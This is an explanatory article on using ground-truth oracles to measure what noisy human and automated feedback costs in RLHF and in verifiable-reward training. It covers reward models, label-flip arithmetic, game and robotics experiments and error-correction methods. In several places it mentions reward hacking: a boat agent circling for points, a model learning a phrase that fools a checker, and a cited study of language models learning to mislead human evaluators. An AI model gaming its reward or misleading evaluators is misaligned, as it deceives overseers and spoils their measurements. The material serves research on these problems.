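# Using ground-truth oracles to measure what imperfect human feedback costs

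## What an oracle comparison is and how it puts a number on the cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for tasks where good work is easy to recognize but hard to define, such as writing a clear summary or answering a question tactfully. People compare outputs, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and training uses those predictions as the reward to increase. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of what developers call post-training, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a check such as an answer key or program tests computes the reward.

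Human evaluators work under time pressure, miss subtle mistakes and disagree with one another, so their judgements contain errors. A developer who trains a model on those judgements would like to know how much better it would have been with perfect ones. On most tasks nobody can tell, because perfect judgements aren't available. But some tasks have a trusted source of correct judgements, such as the score in a game or the known answer to a mathematics exercise, which researchers call an oracle. In an oracle comparison, they train one copy of a model on the oracle's judgements and another on the imperfect ones, then score both with the oracle. The difference between the two scores is the cost of the imperfect feedback.

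### How training on human feedback works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it can follow a user's question. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model.

Evaluators usually express their preferences as comparisons, picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this format because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The evaluators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds on average to answer.

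A reward model gives each response a number, written r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the numbers for two responses A and B into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that A will be chosen 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all comparisons.

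Under this rule, a wrong label can move the scores much more than a correct one. Suppose the reward model already scores the better response two points higher. If the evaluator agrees, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely move. If the evaluator picks the worse response by mistake, the loss is 2.13 and pushes the scores about seven times as hard, in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are.

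The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. A reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

There are two common ways to use a trained reward model. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Both methods optimize the output against the reward model, and the optimization pressure increases with more training steps or a larger n.

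KL distance is the usual measure of how far the output has moved. To compute it, one samples a response from the trained model, divides its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over many samples. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 6 nats, a typical response is roughly 400 times as probable under the trained model as under the starting one. Lambert points out that "distance" is a colloquialism, since the quantity lacks the formal properties of a distance (for example, swapping the two models changes the number). Most reinforcement learning set-ups subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward, so a response needs a higher reward to justify a larger departure from the starting model.

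For best-of-n, researchers usually compute the KL distance with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula gives an upper bound, so the true distance can be lower. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and they advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms.

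### What people want, what they say and what training raises

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that can all loosely be called "the reward". The oracle reward represents what the developers truly want, such as a correct program. The human reward is the judgment that real evaluators give in the time they have. The training reward is the automatic signal that training optimizes, usually from a reward model fitted to human judgments.

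Their programming task shows how much the oracle, human and training rewards can differ. The oracle reward required a program to pass every test in a benchmark's suite, 34 tests on average. The human reward came from students who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had noticed that such evaluators write only two or three simple tests of their own, so they defined the training reward as passing the two easiest tests in the suite. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different humans' verdicts. The full test suite predicted human verdicts less well, with a correlation of only 0.49.

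Errors can therefore enter at two points. People's verdicts differ from what the developers want when a response is hard to check, or when it is long, flattering or confident enough to win approval for its manner alone. The training reward differs from people's verdicts because the reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else. It also picks up any mistakes in those comparisons. An oracle comparison with the right arms can separate these two sources of error.

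### What can serve as an oracle

Experiments have drawn on four kinds of oracle, and each leaves something out.

Games and physics simulators compute an environment score as they run, so an experimenter can consult it at any moment without extra effort. The score measures how many points an agent earned, which may not reflect what the designer had in mind. Wen and colleagues cite a well-known agent that steered a boat in circles, hitting the same target repeatedly, because the game awarded points for it. Many behaviours have no score. When Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to train a simulated robot to do backflips, they could only publish videos and let readers judge.

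For free-form text, experimenters can treat a large reward model as the truth and have it label comparisons in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did. This "gold" reward model can score any response to any prompt as often as needed, but this set-up can't show how people err because no people take part. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because the set-up captures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people intended. They add that reward models may correlate with one another, in which case a proxy could track a gold model more closely than it would a person.

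**Answer keys and test suites.** An answer key holds the correct final answer to each question, and a test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. These oracles suit mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code. An answer key doesn't check reasoning, so a right answer reached by a wrong argument counts as right. The software that matches answers to the key can also fail on trivial differences, such as "1/2" against "0.5". A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, finds that answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct work and test suites mostly by accepting faulty work. A key can also come from human judgment. The key for the reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues used records the majority view of three to five people who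 had no time limit.

No other oracle offers as much certainty as a proof checker. In the programming language Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel mechanically verifies the proofs that mathematicians write. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that this certainty is narrow. The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement expresses the problem that somebody meant to pose. For instance, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can change its meaning. The paper also reports a statement whose assumptions contradicted each other, which made it trivially provable.

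The choice of oracle determines which costs a comparison can measure. Comparing against an answer key measures the cost of mistakes about final answers. If evaluators preferred a clearly explained wrong answer to a muddled right one, that preference counts as an error, even though the developers may also want clarity.

### Changing only the source of the labels

The basic design varies only the source of the labels. Researchers call each version of the training run an arm, and all arms use the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and stopping rule. After training, the experimenters use the oracle to score every arm on questions that weren't used to train any of them.

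In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran all three arms of an oracle comparison on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. In the first, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the actual score. In the second, they hid the score and fitted a reward model to comparisons from a synthetic oracle, which always preferred the clip that had earned more points. In the third, human evaluators, mostly hired contractors, made the comparisons. In many of these environments, an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, which reveals part of the goal whoever supplies the labels. To keep the arms equal, they changed the environments so that the agent no longer received this signal.

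On the robotics tasks, training on 700 oracle comparisons came close to training on the real score. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 from the oracle, so the loss can also be stated as 40% of the labels instead of in points. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace at which contractors worked may explain the shortfall. Uneven pace has nothing to do with judgement, which shows how hard it is to change only the source of the labels. The human results also come from a single run per task, while the others are averages of three to five runs, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

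The same design works when the imperfect judge is a machine. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained an agent on a simulated landing task whose hand-written reward left out the requirement to land on the left. With comparisons from an oracle that included the requirement, 92% of episodes ended in a landing. With comparisons from a language model acting as judge, 27% did, a drop of 65 percentage points. The agent still learned to favour the left, which the judge had been brought in to teach. In calibration before training, the judge had chosen the left-hand landing in 98% of test pairs, but during training it agreed with the oracle on only 60% to 69% of comparisons. Early in training, almost every comparison is between two crashes, and the calibration had not tested whether the judge could tell a bad crash from a slightly less bad one.

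### A worked example

The following figures are invented for illustration. The oracle is an answer key for a set of questions, and a model answers 50% of them correctly before training.

| Arm | Where the reward comes from | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | no training | 50% |
| Oracle arm | the answer key, applied to every response | 72% |
| Middle arm | a reward model built from the key's labels | 66% |
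| Human arm | a reward model built from human labels | 61% |

The cost of feedback is the oracle score reached by training on the oracle minus the oracle score reached by training on the imperfect signal:

cost of feedback = 72 − 61 = 11 points

The middle arm splits this figure. Its reward model learned from labels that contain no mistakes, so whatever it loses against the oracle arm comes from having to learn a proxy from a finite set of comparisons. Whatever the human arm loses beyond that comes from human error:

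11 points = (72 − 66) + (66 − 61) = 6 points from learning a proxy + 5 points from human error

The split matters because the remedies differ. The 6 points may come from several sources. Lambert lists approximation error, where the reward model can't represent the preferences; estimation error, where it overfits the comparisons it was trained on; and optimization error in training the language model itself. More comparisons or a larger reward model may reduce these errors, but better evaluators will not. The reverse is true of the 5 points, at least where the evaluators share a mistake, because more labels with the same mistake only reinforce it.

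The natural way to build the middle arm is to use the answer key to relabel the pairs that people compared. Lambert describes reward models of this type, with a correct response as the chosen one and an incorrect response as the rejected one, and notes that they are ordinary Bradley-Terry models. Many pairs, however, contain two correct or two incorrect responses, which the key can't rank, although a person will still pick one. How the experimenter handles these pairs affects the result. An experimenter can discard them, which leaves the middle arm with fewer labels than the human arm, or record a tie, as Christiano and colleagues did when two clips earned the same score.

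In the example, training on the oracle gained 22 points over the starting model and training on human labels gained 11, so the human arm achieved half of the possible gain. Studies of weak supervisors use a fraction of the same form, called the performance gap recovered. The proportion is useful because an 11-point shortfall is serious if the oracle arm gained 12 points but modest if it gained 60.

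An oracle comparison also needs a control, because some of the gain may not come from the information in the labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 points on a standard test when its rewards were random and by 29.1 points when they were correct. By the arithmetic above, random rewards kept nearly three quarters of the possible gain. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about the cause. If a random-label arm in the worked example had reached 58%, only 3 of the human arm's 11 points of gain would come from what people knew.

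On 500 test questions, the difference between two independent scores near 60% or 65% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 5 points that the example assigns to human error would be hard to distinguish from chance. A real experiment would need more questions, repeated runs or both. The gap also depends on when in training it is measured. If the human arm has started to exploit its reward model's mistakes while the oracle arm is still improving, the gap grows with every further step. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both the final and the best checkpoint.

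The cost can be negative. In the robotics experiments of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained on 1,400 oracle comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the real score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes a car and so seldom gets a reward. The human evaluators gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the game's own score. On a task with a four-legged robot, human labels clearly outperformed the oracle's, apparently because the instructions asked evaluators to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. An oracle's verdicts are correct but not always the most useful for training, so the oracle arm is a reference point rather than an upper limit.

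### Other quantities and how each can mislead

Running every arm takes a lot of work, so many studies report something easier to measure, either alongside the cost or in its place. One such measure is the gap between the proxy's score and the oracle's score for the same model. A widening gap suggests that training is exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The gap is easy to interpret when both scores are percentages, as with a model that passes 90% of easy tests and 60% of all tests. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues first had to shift each reward model's scores until the starting model averaged zero, and adjust the scales as well. The starting model therefore has an average gap of zero before any training. Even after this adjustment, the gap can rank methods wrongly. In their experiments, reinforcement learning opened a larger gap than best-of-n early on but then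 reached a higher peak gold score, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have picked the worse method.

The evaluator's error rate is the share of verdicts that disagree with the oracle. It counts both accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work, and the mix depends on the model being evaluated. The rate can therefore fall without the evaluator becoming more careful. An evaluator who approves everything has an error rate of 50% on a model that is right half the time and 20% on a model that is right 80% of the time.

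Errors also differ in how much damage they do. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows by a short derivation that two judges with the same average error can push a model in different directions, because the effect of a flipped label depends on the pair it belongs to, and the pairs that count come from the model as it changes during training. In the landing task above, a judge with a 2% error rate in calibration went on to produce a cost of 65 points. Some errors even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial according to their effect on the true reward. For example, giving a mediocre response a low reward by mistake can be beneficial, because it can steer the model towards better responses.

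The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts. It bears directly on whether training makes mistakes harder to catch, but it can also rise because training fixed the most obvious mistakes. For example, a model might give 100 wrong answers, of which evaluators accept 20, a rate of 20%. If training then fixes 60 of the most obvious mistakes and evaluators accept 18 of the remaining 40, the rate rises to 45% even though evaluators accept fewer wrong answers than before. Wen and colleagues limit this problem by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

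A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee useful feedback either, because it doesn't measure how often correct work is accepted. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning with a checker that makes random mistakes. They found that the direction of learning depends on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, known as Youden's J. The model improves when J is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and gets steadily worse when it is below zero. Their experiments on Python programming tasks showed the same boundary. An evaluator who accepts 30% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones has a J of 0.65 and teaches well. One who accepts only 10% of wrong answers but just 15% of right ones has a J of 0.05 and provides almost no useful training signal.

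Youden's J can also mislead, because the analysis assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose a checker approves any answer that opens with a particular phrase. If the starting model hardly ever uses the phrase, the false positive rate is close to zero and J looks good. During reinforcement learning, the model may then learn to use the phrase everywhere, and the checker will accept nearly every wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They recommend measuring a checker on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting an oracle reward beside the training reward.

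## What wrong preference labels cost

In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained on 5,500 human labels often performed similarly to agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels. The contractors labelled about a thousand pairs an hour, so the extra 2,200 labels cost around $16 at the US minimum wage, less than the $25 of computing time for each run.

### Human and oracle labels in games

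Results varied a lot between games. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, training on 3,300 oracle labels matched or nearly matched training on the real score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on oracle labels also came close eventually, but the one trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q*bert are confusing to judge. In Enduro and with the four-legged robot, human evaluators helped the agent learn by giving credit for useful intermediate steps, which researchers call reward shaping.

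Shaping can also backfire. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran a similar comparison on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Human labels did better than oracle labels in BeamRider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

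In Pong and Breakout, the player has to keep hitting a ball with a paddle. The annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This feedback produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

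These labels may not have been mistakes. An annotator who dislikes seeing the character die has a different goal from the game's designers, and may label every comparison correctly by that goal. Ibarz and colleagues therefore distinguish mislabelling, where annotators fail to record what they want, from a mismatch between what they want and what the game rewards. To tell the two apart, they flipped oracle labels at set rates and trained agents on them. Their human annotators had made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. Flipping that share of oracle labels made little difference in most games, so mislabelling probably explains little of the loss in Pong and Breakout. In Montezuma's Revenge, it seriously hurt the agent's performance. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and few labels are informative. This may be why a few wrong ones matter so much.

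Even with perfect labels, agents can score far lower than agents trained on the real score. Agents trained on oracle labels scored 85 in Breakout, against 310 with the real score, and 500 in the submarine game Seaquest, against 12,400. In Pong and Private Eye, however, the agents trained on labels did better. The labels covered less than 1% of the agents' steps, so these agents had much less information than those trained on the real score. Comparisons also omit the size of a difference, so a clip worth 10 points gets the same label against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100. In Seaquest, bringing rescued divers to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies, but the labels didn't show how much more.

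### What random flips do

The simplest model of human error is a coin that sometimes reverses the label. Suppose that a careful judge would prefer response A to response B with probability P, and that a random process then flips a share p of all labels. The recorded label favours A in two cases. Either the judge chose A and the label survived, which has probability (1 − p)P, or the judge chose B and a flip reversed it, which has probability p(1 − P). Adding them gives the recorded preference:

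P′ = (1 − p)P + p(1 − P) = p + (1 − 2p)P

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(P − ½)

Randomly flipping each label with probability p multiplies every preference's margin over an even split by 1 − 2p. With a quarter of labels flipped, an 80% preference becomes 65%, so its margin falls from 30 points to 15. The better response still wins most of its comparisons as long as p is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the worse response wins most comparisons.

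The smaller margin takes more labels to detect. For a pair near an even split, the standard error of the observed share is about 1/(2√n) with n labels, with or without flips. Flipping each label with probability p multiplies the margin by 1 − 2p, so detecting it equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels.

| Share of labels flipped | Remaining signal (1 − 2p) | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
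|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

Wrong labels increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor when the preference is clear than when it is close. If the judge prefers A 90% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels multiplies the number needed by about nine, because clean labels for such a pair vary so little that a few are enough.

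This arithmetic gives a rough check on the Atari results. Needing 5,500 labels instead of 3,300 is a 1.67-fold increase, which random flips would produce if they affected about 11% of labels. That rate is just above the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed in their own annotators. The agreement may be a coincidence, because mislabelling was only one suspected cause of the loss.

Flipped labels also distort a reward model's scores, even when they leave the ranking intact. Suppose response A is better than B, B is better than C, and an oracle always picks the better one. If a quarter of the labels for each pair are then flipped, the better response wins 75% of the time in every pair. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts these percentages from the gaps between scores, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so no set of scores can give 75% for all three pairs. With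 equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts 68% for neighbours and 82% for A over C, which preserves the order but makes the gaps partly reflect the error rate.

A developer who knows p can avoid this distortion by training the reward model to predict p + (1 − 2p)P instead of P. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both did this. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to p = 0.05 because a random answer is wrong half the time. The correction doesn't recover the lost information, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

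### Corrupting labels on purpose

Human mistakes are slow to collect, and an experimenter can't set their rate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead uses simulated teachers, each an oracle with one fault. The "mistake" teacher flips 10% of its labels. The "stochastic" teacher picks the better clip with the Bradley-Terry probability, so it errs mostly on close pairs. The "myopic" teacher gives each step of a clip 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the start of a 50-step clip hardly counts. Two other teachers never give a wrong label. One calls a tie when the clips are about equally good, and the other declines to answer when both clips are poor.

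Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and divided each agent's score by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers who called ties or skipped questions, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, agents did better with the teachers who called ties or skipped questions than with the oracle, which answered every question correctly. This may be because a correct label pushes the predicted rewards of two clips apart even when the clips are nearly the same, which makes a tie more useful. Softening each label to 95% for the preferred clip and 5% for the other brought only marginal gains with the mistake teacher.

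*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the damage from that 10% error rate as dramatic, although a similar rate did little harm in most of the Atari games. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The Atari agents started from expert demonstrations, their reward model allowed for random answers, and they had 6,800 labels, while the walking robots had at most 2,000.

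Error rates in the preference labels used to train language models are usually higher than 10%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collect published estimates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers and 21% to 37% for reward models. To test how such errors affect training, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model and used it to label pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies written by a much smaller model. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, then trained the smaller model on them using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen responses without fitting a separate reward model. They measured how often, across test prompts, the gold model rated the trained model's response above the starting model's.

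When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% but did slight harm at 50%, where the labels were pure noise. The steep drop fits the arithmetic of random flips, since going from 30% to 40% quadruples the number of labels required, and so does going from 40% to 45%. The win rate may also understate the harm at low error rates, because it counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

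Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried to limit the damage. Holding the model closer to its starting point generally didn't help, and sometimes made things worse. Discarding pairs on which the gold model had low confidence did help when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though the best threshold removed over half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A developer couldn't copy this filter exactly, because it used the gold model's confidence values, and there is no gold model outside an experiment.

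In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped 25% of labels to imitate human annotators, because annotators typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time. But the rate at which annotators disagree is not their error rate. If two annotators each make independent mistakes at rate p, they disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs. An error rate of 25% would make them disagree 37.5% of the time, near the top of the 25% to 40% range implied by those agreement rates, while 25% disagreement implies an error rate of only about 15%. If annotators share a misconception, however, they can agree and all be wrong.

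Coste and colleagues found that combining the scores of five reward models trained on the same data helped when a quarter of the labels were flipped. In best-of-n sampling, this raised the final gold score over the average for a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The five models differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the data, so much of what a single model learns from noisy labels seems to be due to chance.

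### Why human error is not a random flip

People mislabel some pairs more often than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM, nearly every evaluator will notice. If one response to an upset user offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, evaluators will disagree, and some of their labels will differ from the one the experimenter defined as correct.

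The formula for random flips still holds for a single pair, with p as the error rate on that pair. The effect of an average error rate therefore depends on how the errors are spread across pairs. Suppose evaluators are wrong on 10% of labels overall. If every pair has a 10% error rate, most labels on each pair will favour the better response, so collecting more labels will reveal the correct ranking. If evaluators are always right on 90% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, the factor 1 − 2p equals −1 for the pairs they get wrong, and more labels reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model. The Pong annotators who rewarded hitting the ball over scoring made errors of this kind, and so do evaluators who favour responses that agree with them.

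Errors on close pairs can be milder, because a person who can't tell two responses apart should be right about half the time, and choosing the slightly worse one does little harm. The evidence is mixed on whether such errors are less harmful in practice. Gao, Alon and Metzler compared random flips with two kinds of noise that fall mainly on close pairs, and found no significant difference when the overall error rate was the same.

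Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did find differences. They trained three simulated robots on oracle labels that they had corrupted in several patterns. In one, labels were more likely to be flipped when the two clips were more similar. In another, they flipped the labels on whichever pairs the reward model was least certain about at the time. A third combined the two. All the agents in the table below used the method that Cheng and colleagues designed to resist wrong labels. Higher returns are better.

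| Robot and share of labels flipped | Random flips | Similar clips | Pairs the reward model is unsure of | Similar and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 | 762 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 | 562 |
| HalfCheetah, 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 | 443 | 460 | 326 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 313 | 214 | 195 | 156 |

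Patterned errors usually did more harm than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but often did less on Walker. Across all the patterns Li and colleagues tried, returns at the 10% level were lower than those for random flips in 20 of 24 cases. Each figure is an average of five runs, and standard deviations often exceed 100 points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

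This is partly because the noise-resistant method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions. If the reward model gives a recorded choice a very low probability, the method treats the label as wrong and reverses it. It discards moderately surprising labels and trains on the rest. When the reward model gives both options in a pair equal probability, a wrong label is no more surprising than a right one, so the filter can't catch it. Li and colleagues also ran three methods without such a filter. The filtering method fell short of the best method in 94% of the settings on HalfCheetah and in more than half on the other two robots.

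Gao, Alon and Metzler may have found so little difference between types of noise because of how they generated the errors. Their noisy judges were less reliable on close pairs, but were still more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. Li and colleagues instead flipped every label on the pairs that the reward model was least sure of. A person who finds a pair difficult would more likely guess, and guessing does less damage than consistently choosing the wrong answer. Li and colleagues' robot results may therefore overstate the harm from evaluators' uncertainty. They are a better guide to what happens when evaluators consistently misread or fail to notice some feature.

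Li and colleagues studied errors that no experimenter had designed by using vision-language models as teachers. The models compared images from CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole. The smallest model gave the wrong answer on 45.8% of pairs, yet the agent it trained reached a return of −201, where zero would be best. An agent trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes involved similar images, so its labels could still distinguish an upright pole from a falling one. A larger model was wrong on 7% of pairs, but its agent scored −158, compared with −22 for random flips at that rate. The larger models had a single run each, so that reversal is weak evidence. In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, none of the teachers succeeded. The goal sometimes hid most of the ball, so a human judge could miss it too.

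### Adding a few clean labels

If error rates differ from case to case, correcting for one overall rate overcorrects some labels and undercorrects others. Pan and colleagues' method estimates a separate error rate for each response, using a small set of clean labels. It uses yes-or-no labels on single responses instead of comparisons, because users of a product click "like" far more readily than they compare two answers.

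The method, called CleanRM, first trains a network to estimate two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response received a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad response received a good one. If P is the probability that a response is truly good, the probability that its label is good is ν + (1 − μ − ν)P. This is the earlier flip formula with a separate rate for each direction. Inverting it turns each noisy label into an estimate of the clean one. Training adjusts the error rates until the corrected noisy set resembles the clean set, meaning that similar responses have similar labels in both.

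CleanRM then trains the reward model with a loss that compensates for the estimated errors. Write L(good) for the ordinary loss when the label is good and L(bad) for the loss when it is bad. A response with a good label contributes

[(1 − ν) L(good) − μ L(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

When both error rates are 25%, a good label contributes 1.5 L(good) − 0.5 L(bad), and a bad label contributes 1.5 L(bad) − 0.5 L(good). For a truly good response, three quarters of the labels are good and one quarter are bad, so the average contribution is L(good), as if every label had been correct. But the larger weights make individual contributions vary more, so noisy data remain less informative than clean data.

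Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels clean in three public datasets and corrupted the rest, with error rates that varied from response to response. They scored each reward model by R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that its predictions explain. A negative R² means that the model does worse than one that always predicts the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
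|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Correction with a single error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM, with a rate for each response | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Using a single error rate gave between a quarter and just over half of CleanRM's improvement, so letting the rate vary accounted for much of the benefit. The strongest of the 20 rival methods came closer to CleanRM, scoring 0.29, 0.47 and 0.77. In another test, on UltraFeedback, the experimenters varied the error rate from 5% to 20%. Even at 20%, and with only a fifth of the clean labels, R² stayed above 0.47.

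The better reward models also led to safer language models. After reinforcement learning with the uncorrected reward model, the language model Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 67% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, compared with 79% after training with CleanRM's reward model. Another language model judged which responses were safe, so these figures depend on a second imperfect evaluator. The experiments also assume that the "clean" labels are correct, but in UltraFeedback those labels come from scores that GPT-4 assigned.

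These experiments measure how much of the damage from wrong labels a correction can undo. They don't measure the total damage, because they include no reward model trained entirely on clean labels. The correction also requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every response. If evaluators judge some type of response so badly that their labels tend to indicate the opposite of the truth, the method isn't guaranteed to recover the truth.

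## What wrong answers and faulty checkers cost when rewards are verifiable

CleanRM requires that two error rates add up to less than 1, and the same condition appears when an answer key or a test suite computes the reward. These rewards need no reward model, but they can still be wrong if the key holds a wrong answer or if the checking program misjudges a response. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, regard faulty programs as an engineering problem that developers can often fix, and wrong keys as a more persistent problem.

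### How GRPO learns from a checker

Most experiments on these errors use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each response with other responses to the same question, in four steps:

1. The model generates a group of responses to one question, often 16.
2. The checker gives each response a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't.
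3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the checker also accepts one wrong response, all five accepted responses have an advantage of +1.48, and the update reinforces the wrong response as strongly as the correct ones. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

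Youden's J, which Rad and colleagues used to separate learning from collapse, follows from step 3. On average, a correct response earns a reward equal to the true positive rate, and a wrong response earns one equal to the false positive rate. The difference between them is J, and subtracting the group average doesn't change it. Dividing by the standard deviation σ then puts correct responses ahead of wrong ones by J/σ. Since the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate,

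J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Correct responses therefore come out ahead whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1.

Rad and colleagues also worked out how fast the model improves. If w is the probability that it answers a question wrongly and η is the learning rate, then w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

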